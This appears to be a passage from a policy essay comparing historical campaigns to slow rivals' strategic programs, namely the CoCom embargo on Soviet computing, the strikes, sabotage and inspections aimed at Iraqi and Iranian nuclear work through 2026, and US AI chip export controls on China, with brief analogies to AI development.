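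There are good reasons to doubt Reed's account. Weiss mentioned flawed turbines on a gas pipeline but no explosion. He did not propose the scheme to the director of the CIA until January 1982, which left only a few months to alter the software, let the KGB steal it and wait for engineers to install it. Nobody has published Soviet records or satellite images that confirm the blast. Vasily Pchelintsev, who had led the KGB in the region, said in 2004 that Reed probably meant an accident near Tobolsk in April 1982. Pchelintsev blamed that accident on poor construction and said workers had repaired the damage within a day.

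Doctored exports probably did some harm, but without the explosion there is little evidence of how much. They could also have slowed the Soviets by making them test whatever they stole. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, later used the same principle.

The US Defense Department also used the documents to estimate how much theft had helped the Soviet Union. It calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. If that is right, Western technology gained Soviet chipmakers about six years, and a tighter embargo could have made a large difference. But the department was campaigning for tighter controls, and its figure is hard to reconcile with the CIA's 1986 estimate that Soviet semiconductors were still eight to nine years behind.

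### Embargo or central planning?

Some officials and scholars give CoCom substantial credit. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Philip Hanson, an economist who studied Soviet use of Western technology, concluded that the embargo "probably" held back Soviet military development in an important way. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* says that CoCom effectively "worked". In its 1986 report, the CIA was less confident, calling export controls only "possibly" a factor in the semiconductor gap.

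Soviet factories could fall far short of capacity even when the embargo did not keep Western technology from them, which helps separate the embargo's effects from other causes. In the 1970s a Japanese company sold the Soviet Union a complete factory for plated-wire memory, a durable kind of computer memory, along with documentation for building more. The factory, in Yerevan, could make 120 million bits of memory a year. According to the CIA's 1985 report, it made fewer than eight million in its first 18 months, under 5 percent of capacity, because Soviet metals were of poor quality.

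The Soviet Union also made poor use of imported office equipment. Merton cites a 1975 survey which found that 85 percent of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand, years after Xerox had sold the country 4,000 photocopiers. Goodman found that Soviet computer specialists made poor use of the Western contacts and literature open to them, partly because their own government restricted travel and kept research secret.

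Central planning explains much of this waste. Computer factory managers earned rewards for meeting production quotas, so they had little reason to repair machines after delivery or to interrupt production to introduce a better design. A broken part that an American customer could replace in hours or days might take a year to replace in the Soviet Union. One institute in Uzbekistan had run an expensive Ryad computer for three years without air conditioning, and the machine kept overheating.

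Hungary and East Germany also had planned economies and faced the same embargo, but Goodman thought their computer industries were in some ways more sophisticated than the Soviet one, perhaps because they had more contact with the West. Japanese companies copied IBM's architecture more successfully than anyone else, so copying alone did not make a country fall behind. But Japan had both competitive markets and free access to Western technology, so its success cannot show which of the two the Soviet Union needed more.

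The causes also affected one another. Cappiello (2010), in *Minding the Gap*, argues that changes in Western controls during the 1960s led to changes in Soviet technology policy, so the embargo may have influenced decisions that look purely domestic. The best remaining evidence would be Soviet factory records of what managers requested, what they didn't get, and how long each shortage delayed production. If factories did equally badly with controlled and freely traded equipment, that would suggest planning was the main problem. If projects stalled until a particular Western machine arrived and then recovered, that would suggest the embargo had a larger effect.

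Present evidence suggests that the Soviet Union would have lagged in computing even without CoCom, and that the embargo probably added a few years to the lag. The embargo probably mattered most for chip-making equipment, which was harder to copy than software and which the KGB worked hard to steal.

### The end of the embargo

CoCom loosened its controls as the Cold War wound down. Tech Monitor reported that members agreed in 1991 to halve the list of controlled civilian technologies, a year after cutting it by a third. Western companies could then sell minicomputers, personal computers and workstations to the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, and CoCom shut down on March 31, 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, names no target countries and lets each member decide what to export.

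The United States therefore never found out whether it could have maintained the embargo indefinitely. It stayed ahead in computing for more than four decades, mainly because its own industry kept advancing. The CIA wrote in 1985 that the Soviets had made progress in computers, but that rapid advances in the West and Japan had overwhelmed that progress. If American computing had stopped advancing in 1970, the Soviet Union would probably have matched it within about a decade, even with the embargo.

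The lag also did not stop the Soviet Union from remaining a military superpower. The CIA believed the Soviets had enough computers for high-priority projects that needed only a few, and Soviet engineers put three computers on each long-range missile in case one failed. The lag probably did more harm to work that needed very fast computers, such as missile defense. Training a leading AI model is closer to that kind of work, so an embargo could hurt an AI program more than CoCom hurt Soviet missiles. But the Soviet Union was unusually easy to hold back, because its own economic system wasted much of the technology that got through.

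## Attacks on the Iraqi and Iranian nuclear programs, 1981 to 2026

The Soviet Union and China could do serious harm to any country that attacked their nuclear programs, but Iraq and Iran were much weaker. Neither had nuclear weapons, and Israel and the United States could bomb both while losing few aircraft. For more than four decades, Israel and the United States used sabotage, assassination, sanctions, air strikes and, in Iraq, invasion. Iraq's program ended after the country lost a war in 1991 and inspectors dismantled it. Iran lost its main enrichment plants in 2025, but international inspectors still cannot account for some of its uranium, enough to make about ten bombs.

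### The raid on Osirak

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor, usually called Osirak, for a site near Baghdad. Iraq could try to use the reactor to make plutonium for a bomb. Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice president, publicly called the purchase the first real step toward an Arab atomic weapon.

Israel tried sabotage before it bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor. In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (2005), Reiter recounts that Israeli agents set off explosions at a French factory in April 1979, damaging the reactor's cores. They may also have murdered an Egyptian and two Iraqi engineers. The project continued, and on June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the main reactor in less than two minutes, before it had begun to operate.

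Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said in 2002 that the raid had delayed Iraq by as much as 15 years. Reiter thinks the raid gained very little, because Osirak was poorly suited to making a bomb. Even the most compact bomb design needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium. Reiter collects estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could have made if nobody had interfered, and the last column of the table converts them into time.

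| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 8 kg | About 8 months |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |

The US Congressional Research Service was the most skeptical, estimating that Iraq would most likely have needed 10 to 30 years to make enough material for one bomb.

Iraq would also have had to hide the work. To get enough plutonium for a single weapon, its staff would have had to move highly radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. French technicians worked at the site every day, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, would have come every two to four weeks. France supplied the fuel and could have cut off the supply. It also planned to switch from uranium enriched to 93 percent, which can be used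 in a bomb, to fuel enriched to only 7 percent.

Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, argued after the raid that Iraq could have evaded these checks. In 1980 it had kept inspectors out for a few months, saying an Iranian air raid had made the building unsafe. Reiter answers that some French technicians stayed throughout and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. This is a good reply to the concern that Iraq might cheat secretly, but a weaker one to the concern that it might expel the inspectors and technicians and race to build a bomb. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq did start a crash effort to turn its French and Soviet reactor fuel into a weapon, but it had too little time to finish.

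### Iraq's hidden program

Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) and found that the raid had mixed effects. In her account, Iraq had no nuclear weapons program before the attack. The attack prompted Saddam to start a covert one, but also forced his scientists to take a slower, harder technical route. Ten years later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

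Her account partly conflicts with Reiter's, since he reports that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon in December 1979. Both could be right if the order had produced little by 1981. The effort expanded after the raid. In September 1981 Saddam freed Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist whom he had detained, to work on enriching uranium. By a widely quoted count, the program grew from 400 scientists and technicians with a budget of $400 million to 7,000 people and $10 billion. The figures are rough, and some of the growth might have happened without the raid, because Iraq was at war with Iran and feared Israel's nuclear arsenal.

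Jafar's teams relied mainly on calutrons, machines that use a magnet to bend a beam of uranium atoms so that the lighter U-235 lands in a different place from the rest. The United States had enriched uranium this way for the Hiroshima bomb and published much of the design. It later largely abandoned the method because it wasted electricity, and Western analysts were looking for more modern equipment. The IAEA inspected only the material and buildings that Iraq declared. Its inspectors regularly visited the nuclear center at Tuwaitha and found nothing wrong, while Iraqi scientists did secret work elsewhere on the same site.

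American planners began the 1991 Gulf War air campaign with two Iraqi nuclear sites on their target list. Inspectors who arrived after the war identified about twenty. Bombing had damaged several of them, but the coalition could not have destroyed the program from the air because it did not know where most of it was.

It is hard to say whether Israel gained or lost time by destroying Osirak. The raid probably gained several years if Iraq would otherwise have expelled the French and made plutonium in the mid-1980s. If inspections would have prevented that, the raid gained no time and helped push the work into hiding. *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran’s nuclear programme* (Messmer, 2024) treats the case as a warning about miscalculation. Saddam had no bomb in 1991, as the raid's admirers point out, but the hidden program might have produced one if he had waited a few years to invade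 Kuwait.

### How inspectors ended it

In April 1991 the UN Security Council made the end of Iraq's nuclear weapons program a condition of the ceasefire. Inspectors could go anywhere in the country, and American spy planes helped them. Iraq still tried to cheat. That June, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots when an inspection team photographed trucks carrying away calutron parts. In September another team found program documents in Baghdad and refused to give them back, so Iraqi guards kept the inspectors in a parking lot for four days.

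The inspectors continued their work for seven years. They destroyed the calutrons and blew up the main weapons design center, and by early 1994 they had shipped the last highly enriched uranium out of the country. In 1995 Saddam's son-in-law defected, and the Iraqi government, afraid of what he would reveal, handed over a large cache of documents. By 1998 the IAEA saw no sign that Iraq could still make useful amounts of bomb material.

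No air raid achieved anything comparable to the UN inspections in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. But the inspectors worked under conditions that few states would accept voluntarily. Iraq had just lost the war, its enemies controlled much of its airspace, and the Security Council blocked most of its trade until it complied. Those sanctions caused severe hardship for ordinary Iraqis. A leading AI power that wanted to inspect a rival great power's data centers in the same way would first have to defeat that rival.

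### The program that no longer existed

The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before another American and British bombing campaign, and stayed away for four years. Without them, US intelligence agencies had to guess whether Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. In October 2002 they judged that it was, partly because Iraq had tried to import high-strength aluminum tubes that could have served as centrifuge parts. The tubes were actually for artillery rockets. Inspectors returned that November and told the Security Council in March 2003, two weeks before the United States invaded, that they had found no evidence of a revived program.

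After the invasion, an American-led team of more than a thousand people searched the country. It concluded in 2004 that Saddam had ended the program in 1991 and made no concerted effort to restart it. By then, the United States was fighting an insurgency in which more than 4,000 of its troops would die, along with over 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

The two intelligence failures are related, because analysts embarrassed by what they had missed in 1991 were inclined to assume the worst in 2002. Saddam also encouraged doubt because he wanted Iran to fear him. A state that tries to suppress a rival's program for decades therefore risks overlooking a real program or starting a war over one that had already ended.

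Braut-Hegghammer also draws a bleak lesson from the years between the wars about an attacker's options after a first bombing, which are to strike again, contain the target or overthrow its government. She thinks that in Iraq the air strikes did little, containment broke down and regime change was disastrous. Her judgment on containment seems too harsh with regard to the nuclear program, which Iraq never revived, but fairer with regard to the sanctions, which were losing support by 2001. Nobody can know whether Iraq would have restarted the program once the sanctions ended.

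### Stuxnet and the killing of scientists

Iran built its own enrichment industry, which made its nuclear program harder to stop than one that depended on a single imported reactor. The main machines are centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift outward. Each centrifuge enriches the uranium only slightly, so engineers connect them in long chains. An exiled opposition group revealed the first large enrichment site, at Natanz, in 2002.

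The United States and Israel attacked Natanz with a computer worm later known as Stuxnet. The plant's control systems had no connection to the internet, so the worm traveled on USB drives and other equipment that contractors carried inside. It sabotaged only Siemens controllers connected to the right kind of motor. It ran the centrifuges too fast for a short time, and weeks later too slowly, which put stress on the rotors. Meanwhile, it showed the operators recordings of normal readings. Iranian engineers saw machines breaking and could easily have blamed poor parts or their own mistakes. Proposals to sabotage AI training runs also rely on engineers mistaking sabotage for ordinary faults.

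The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that the Stuxnet worm destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz in late 2009 and early 2010. Iran replaced them within months, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing in 2010. Some American officials claimed that the worm delayed the program by 18 months to two years, but the production record fits a shorter delay. Stuxnet also accidentally spread far beyond Iran. Security researchers found it in June 2010 and published how it worked, so the attackers could not use it again.

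Gunmen and bombers killed four Iranian scientists between January 2010 and January 2012, and Iran and many outside experts link the attackers to Israel. Another scientist, Fereydoon Abbasi, survived a car bomb and soon became head of Iran's atomic energy organization. The killings may have frightened off recruits and deprived the program of some expertise, but any delay is hard to detect in its output. By 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, more than twice as many as before Stuxnet.

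After a later round of attacks, Iran enriched more uranium and allowed less inspection. In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's earlier weapons research. Within days the Iranian parliament passed a law ordering enrichment to 20 percent and threatening to restrict inspectors. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz, and that month Iran began enriching to 60 percent for the first time. Iran may have wanted to take these steps anyway to gain leverage in talks with a new American president, but the attacks gave it an occasion and a public justification.

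### Fordow and the 2015 agreement

In September 2009 the American, British and French leaders announced that Iran was building a second enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, near the city of Qom. Iran had told the IAEA about the plant only days earlier, apparently because it realized that Western intelligence had found it. The plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, far too few to fuel a power station but enough to make material for about one bomb a year. Western intelligence had found the plant before it could operate, but Iran had already dug the site and started fitting it out, and Israel had no bomb that could reach it.

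Sanctions hurt Iran more than sabotage did. By 2013, American and European sanctions had cut its oil exports by about half, and its economy was shrinking. Iran kept adding centrifuges, but the sanctions gave it a reason to negotiate, and in July 2015 it accepted strict limits on its nuclear program in exchange for sanctions relief.

Under the agreement Iran removed about 13,000 centrifuges, roughly thirteen times as many as Stuxnet is thought to have broken. It gave up about 98 percent of its enriched uranium, stopped enriching at Fordow and let inspectors monitor its whole supply chain, from uranium mines to centrifuge workshops. American officials estimated that Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, rose from two or three months to about a year.

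The agreement's main limits were due to expire after 10 to 15 years, so even full compliance would only have postponed the problem. Critics also objected that it left Iran with its knowledge and some of its machines. The agreement broke down well before the limits expired, more because of an American election than because of Iranian deception. President Donald Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, although the IAEA had found Iran in compliance, and Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. By 2024 American officials estimated that Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in one or two weeks.

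### The strikes of June 2025

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran was violating its inspection obligations. Israel attacked the next morning and kept bombing until June 24. It also killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists, including Abbasi, who had survived the car bomb 15 years earlier. On June 22, American aircraft dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan, where Iran kept much of its enriched uranium.

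American estimates of the damage varied widely. Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the sites. A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency put the delay at a few months, and in July the Pentagon settled on one to two years. But Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the campaign destroyed or badly damaged every known enrichment plant but one.

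The exception is a fourth plant, at Isfahan, which Iran declared to the IAEA on June 12. Inspectors were due to visit on June 13, the day the bombing began, and have never been inside. Diplomats told Reuters they believed the plant was in a tunnel network that the strikes had targeted, but the IAEA does not know exactly where it is or whether it holds any uranium.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report to the agency's board, describes what Iran had when the bombing started.

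| Enrichment level | Uranium in gas form, June 13, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 kg |
| Up to 60% | 440.9 kg |

If Iran enriched its 440.9 kilograms of 60 percent enriched uranium a little further, it would have enough for about ten bombs. Weapons usually need uranium enriched to about 90 percent, but most of the enrichment work is already done by the time it reaches 60 percent, so a small hidden plant could do the rest. The material fits in a few dozen canisters that trucks can carry, so Iran could have moved some of it before or after the strikes.

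Iran responded to the June strikes by restricting outside monitoring of its nuclear program. On July 2 its president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. In September Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on steps to resume inspections, but Iran never carried them out. After the agency's board passed a resolution criticizing Iran in November, Iran's foreign minister declared the deal terminated (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). In February 2026 the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium. Iran refused the agency's request to visit, citing the attacks and the threat of more.

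### The war of 2026

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, eight months after the first strikes and well within the Pentagon's estimate of how long those strikes had delayed the nuclear program. They killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other officials. Preventing an Iranian bomb was only one of their stated aims, and most of the early targets were command posts, air defenses and missile sites. Later strikes damaged the entrance buildings at Natanz and a plant that makes heavy water, which some reactors use. One strike destroyed or damaged a structure about 350 meters from the working nuclear power reactor at Bushehr.

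Iran had no nuclear weapons, but it could still harm the attackers and their partners. It fired missiles and drones at Israel, at American bases and at Gulf states, and blocked shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, causing the largest oil supply disruption on record. Thousands of people died. By November the war had cost the US military $48.3 billion, and the president's party had just lost control of Congress. Many observers attributed the loss partly to high prices and an unpopular war. A ceasefire and a June memorandum to end the war did not hold, and in December an American naval blockade was still in place.

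These events did little to settle the nuclear question. Three months into the war, Shafaq News reported that the IAEA's overall assessment of Iran's nuclear program had barely changed. Ynetnews' *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported in August that experts thought the key sites were badly damaged, but that Iran might still hold the uranium.

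### What survives in Iran

In November 2026 the IAEA told its members that it still could not verify the status of Iran's near-weapons-grade uranium. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant since the June 2025 strikes. Under the agency's guidelines, they should check such highly enriched material every month. Inspectors have had no access to centrifuge workshops since February 2021, so the gap in knowledge about centrifuges is even older.

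CIA director John Ratcliffe was much more confident on December 5. He said that American intelligence on Iran's nuclear activities was "exquisite" and that the United States knew where the uranium was, according to i24NEWS's *CIA chief* (2026). He may be right, since the CIA has spies, intercepted messages and satellites that the IAEA lacks. But his claim deserves some caution, because he gave no evidence that outsiders can check, his government has an interest in sounding certain, and its confident claims about hidden weapons in Iraq in 2003 were wrong. It had also recently offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's program, which suggests that it still has questions.

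Attackers might be unable to remove or destroy Iran's uranium even if they knew exactly where it was. CNN reported in June that Iran had collapsed tunnels and laid mines at their entrances to seal the uranium in. American intelligence sources said this would make the material harder to remove or destroy, according to *Iran seals uranium stockpiles, complicating US transfer plans* (Crissy, 2026). The rubble also blocks Iran's own access. If all the uranium is behind it, satellites could see Iranian crews digging, which would give the attackers some warning. They would not get this warning if Iran used uranium it had moved elsewhere before sealing the tunnels.

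Meanwhile, Iran appears to be building deeper underground. Anadolu Ajansı's *İran'ın İsfahan ve Natanz nükleer sahaları arasında hızla yer altı tesisi* (2026) reports a claim by the Institute for Science and International Security that Iran is building a fortified site inside a mountain, 62 kilometers from both Isfahan and another mountain site near Natanz. The new site's purpose is uncertain. The institute says that Iran has many dispersed underground sites, but that work on this one is unusually fast.

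The attacks' effect on Iran's intentions is unclear. Iran says its program is peaceful, and it told the IAEA in November that inspections could resume once conditions allowed, though not while Trump was threatening more attacks. Before the June memorandum, CIA director John Ratcliffe warned that Iran was unwilling to make nuclear concessions, according to an Axios account in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran unwilling to make nuclear concessions, CIA director warns, citing US intelligence*. Khamenei had ruled that Islam forbids nuclear weapons, but Ratcliffe now believes that the Revolutionary Guards, a powerful branch of the armed forces, run the country. The Guards may want a bomb more than Khamenei did, or they may fear that building one would bring another attack.

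Iran's history gives some support to the second possibility. The IAEA and Western governments believe that Iran had an organized weapons program until 2003. It stopped around the time that Iran's secret nuclear sites were exposed and the United States invaded neighboring Iraq. A credible threat may have persuaded Iran to stop the program, but Iran kept its enrichment plants and expertise.

### Does bombing nuclear facilities work?

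Osirak is the most prominent case in this argument, but Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which states targeted the nuclear sites of countries without nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, built a larger data set of every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found little evidence that fear of retaliation or international condemnation holds attackers back. States were more likely to attack when they thought the target might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways, and they would accept serious consequences to stop a rival they feared enough.

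That finding explains when states attack, but it is of little use in judging whether the attacks succeed. In the Second World War, Allied saboteurs and bombers stopped Norway's heavy water from reaching German scientists, but the German program was small and probably would not have produced a bomb in time anyway. Israel destroyed a secret Syrian reactor in 2007 and Syria never rebuilt it, but Syria had relied on North Korean help and fell into civil war four years later. Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished Bushehr power plant in the 1980s, but the plant eventually opened with Russian help and was still running in 2026.

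The clearest successes involved a single site that the targeted state could not replace without foreign help. Attackers also choose targets that look easy to destroy, so the record probably makes bombing seem more effective than it would be against a large, dispersed program. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief from the journal International Security, similarly warns that strikes may halt a program for a while but can also drive it underground and give the attacker a false sense of security.

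The campaigns against Iraq and Iran allow a rougher comparison between methods.

| Measure | What the target lost | Time gained | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak raid, 1981 | One reactor | Disputed, from almost none to many years | Iraq began a large secret enrichment effort |
| Inspections in Iraq, 1991–98 | Nearly the whole program | The program never revived | Inspectors left, and the US invaded in error |
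| Stuxnet, 2009–10 | About 1,000 centrifuges | Months, or two years at most | Iran replaced them and added more |
| Agreement with Iran, 2015 | About 13,000 centrifuges and most of its uranium | Breakout time of about a year while it held | The US left in 2018, and Iran resumed |
| Strikes of June 2025 | The main enrichment plants | One to two years, by the Pentagon's estimate | Iran shut out inspectors, and war followed in eight months |

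Each attack delayed the target's program by only months or a few years, so the attackers had to strike again. The programs shrank most when inspectors were in the country, which Iraq had to accept after a defeat and Iran accepted as part of a bargain. Attacks almost always made the target more secretive. They affected its determination less consistently, since Saddam expanded his program after 1981 while Syria gave up on its reactor.

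Bombing and inspection also interfere with each other. Inspectors give an attacker its best information about where the parts of a nuclear program are, and a government that has just been bombed has good reason to suspect them of picking the next targets. Iran has complained to the IAEA about this danger and stressed that the agency must keep its information confidential. Each strike therefore tends to leave the attacker less well informed for the next one. A purely negotiated approach requires trust that may not exist. Ratcliffe said in his December interview that he does not trust the word of America's main adversaries, according to PBS News' *CIA chief says Russia won't end Ukraine war this winter* (2026). A government that thinks that way will want inspectors before it stops threatening to bomb.

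Israel's record shows that a democracy can keep up such a campaign through changes of government. Governments of different parties attacked Iraqi and then Iranian nuclear work on and off for more than 40 years, and covert action did them little political harm at home. The United States was much less consistent. It made a nuclear agreement with Iran under one president and abandoned it under the next.

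An AI program would be easier to set back than Iran's nuclear program in one way. Iran makes its own centrifuges, while few countries can make advanced chips, so a destroyed data center could take longer to replace than a broken centrifuge cascade. But a trained model's weights, like the uranium under Isfahan, can survive the loss of the facility that produced them, and they are much easier to hide than uranium because they fit on a few disks.

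## US chip controls on China, 2022 to 2026

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the best AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. It is the only sustained campaign so far to hold back a rival state's AI program. Shortly before it began, Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, said that the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain key technologies. Four years later, China has about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, but its best models are only months behind the best American models.

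### The choke points

A few companies dominate each stage of making an AI chip. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips, and customers have so much software written for Nvidia chips that switching to another brand is expensive. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's designs. To print the finest circuits, it uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply data fast enough that it doesn't have to wait. Almost all of this memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

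Washington can control most of this trade by itself, whereas CoCom, the Cold War embargo committee, could act only by unanimous vote. American law covers some foreign-made goods if their makers used American technology, so TSMC needs permission from Washington to make an advanced chip for Huawei, the company that designs China's main AI chips. But the United States still relies on the Netherlands and Japan to restrict some of the machines and repairs their companies sell. A bill in the Senate would compel both governments to match American limits, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

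The Dutch government has never let ASML sell China an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose light has a longer wavelength. It can still make fairly advanced chips by printing the same layer in several passes, but this takes longer and ruins more chips.

### Changing rules

The chip controls grew out of narrower measures. CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), a think-tank report, dates the first controls on chipmaking equipment to 2019. The United States also restricted sales to Huawei that year.

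| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US requires licenses to sell China advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them |
| October 2023 | The US lowers the limits to catch chips that Nvidia had designed to comply |
| December 2024 | The US adds high-bandwidth memory and more equipment |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration announces limits on chip exports to most of the world |
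| April 2025 | The US requires a license for the H20, Nvidia's newest chip for China |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration drops the worldwide limits before enforcing them |
| July 2025 | The US lets H20 sales resume, and China then restricts H20 imports |
| December 2025 | President Trump agrees to let approved Chinese customers buy the stronger H200 |
| November 2026 | The US restricts Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centers |

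Before the April 2025 ban, a gap in the rules let China import H20 chips in large quantities. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, puts these imports at almost $18 billion. Together, the chips had about as much processing power as 220,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or 220,000 H100-equivalents (H100e).

The H200 decision was a larger concession because that chip is more powerful than the H100. In return, the US government was to receive a quarter of the revenue. In April 2026, Epoch AI was still uncertain how much the looser policy had affected legal shipments.

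### The November 2026 rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent remote access to chips it was barred from buying. This was legal because the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and repeated this view in 2014 (Wiley law firm, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). Engineers in Beijing could therefore train a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia without anyone needing a license.

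The Bureau of Industry and Security released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on November 16, 2026, and the rule took effect three days later. Suppliers need a license to send advanced chips to any data center they know will provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China or Macau, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore is also covered. The same restriction applies to companies from other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran.

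*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, also gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. A startup could still rent enough chips for small experiments, but the largest training runs use many thousands.

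Linked data centers count as one, so a customer cannot get around the limit by splitting a job among them. The rule also covers data centers that import chips for other customers and later take on a Chinese company. Data centers that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies must get a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The bureau will judge applications case by case and could approve some.

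The rule also requires licenses to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if monthly reports cover their shipments, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The bureau threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter limits on chips.

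Chinese companies may still legally use foreign data centers to recommend products and videos. They can also still rent chips inside the United States, as Stan (2026) notes in *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*. This exception is less odd than it looks, because Washington can easily cut off a company that trains its models there. A more serious weakness is that the rule depends on what suppliers know about their customers, and a Chinese company can hide behind a front company.

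The effects began within weeks. *No Red Flags*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), cites reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Some data center operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had put loans for related projects on hold.

### Beijing's response

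On November 17, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States insisted on "going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). One obvious countermeasure was to restrict mineral exports. Stan describes an unwritten bargain in which Washington holds off on new technology controls while China keeps supplying critical minerals. China had suspended a ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in electronics and weapons, and the suspension was due to end on November 27.

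Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the rule took effect. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they were friendly but left the chip dispute unresolved. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). They expected to meet again in Miami in December, and their trade truce was due to last until January 10, 2027.

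On November 24 China extended the suspension of its mineral ban until January 27, 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items* (2026). The previous suspension had lasted a year. The shorter one lets Beijing avoid a dispute now and restore the ban three weeks before the February deadline for data centers, when Chinese companies may still not know whether they will lose their rented chips.

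### The gap in chips

Epoch AI's central estimates are that China had about 2 million H100e by the end of 2025, or roughly 9 percent of the world's AI computing power. In an earlier 2025 count, which covered only the large computing clusters it could identify, Epoch found about 75 percent of the performance in the United States and 15 percent in China. Both sets of figures are imprecise because companies do not publish full lists of their chips.

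China's own factories are far from closing the gap. An analysis of product roadmaps cited by Anthropic found that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The percentage falls because Nvidia's output is growing so quickly. The comparison leaves out both the AI chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves and the chips of Huawei's Chinese competitors. Another study Anthropic cites estimates that America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its controls.

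The effect of the controls on China is easier to see than the effect of those on the Soviet Union, whose factories often wasted the foreign technology they received. Chinese AI companies know how to use Nvidia's chips and want more of them. Executives at leading Chinese developers say scarce computing power limits their progress, and they blame export controls. Without the controls, those companies would have bought many more chips, but they would probably still have had fewer than American companies, which have more revenue and investment to spend.

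### Smuggled chips

Smuggling accounts for much of the difference between the AI computing power China can legally get and what it has. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025 (90 percent confidence interval). Its median estimate is 660,000, about a third of the country's total.

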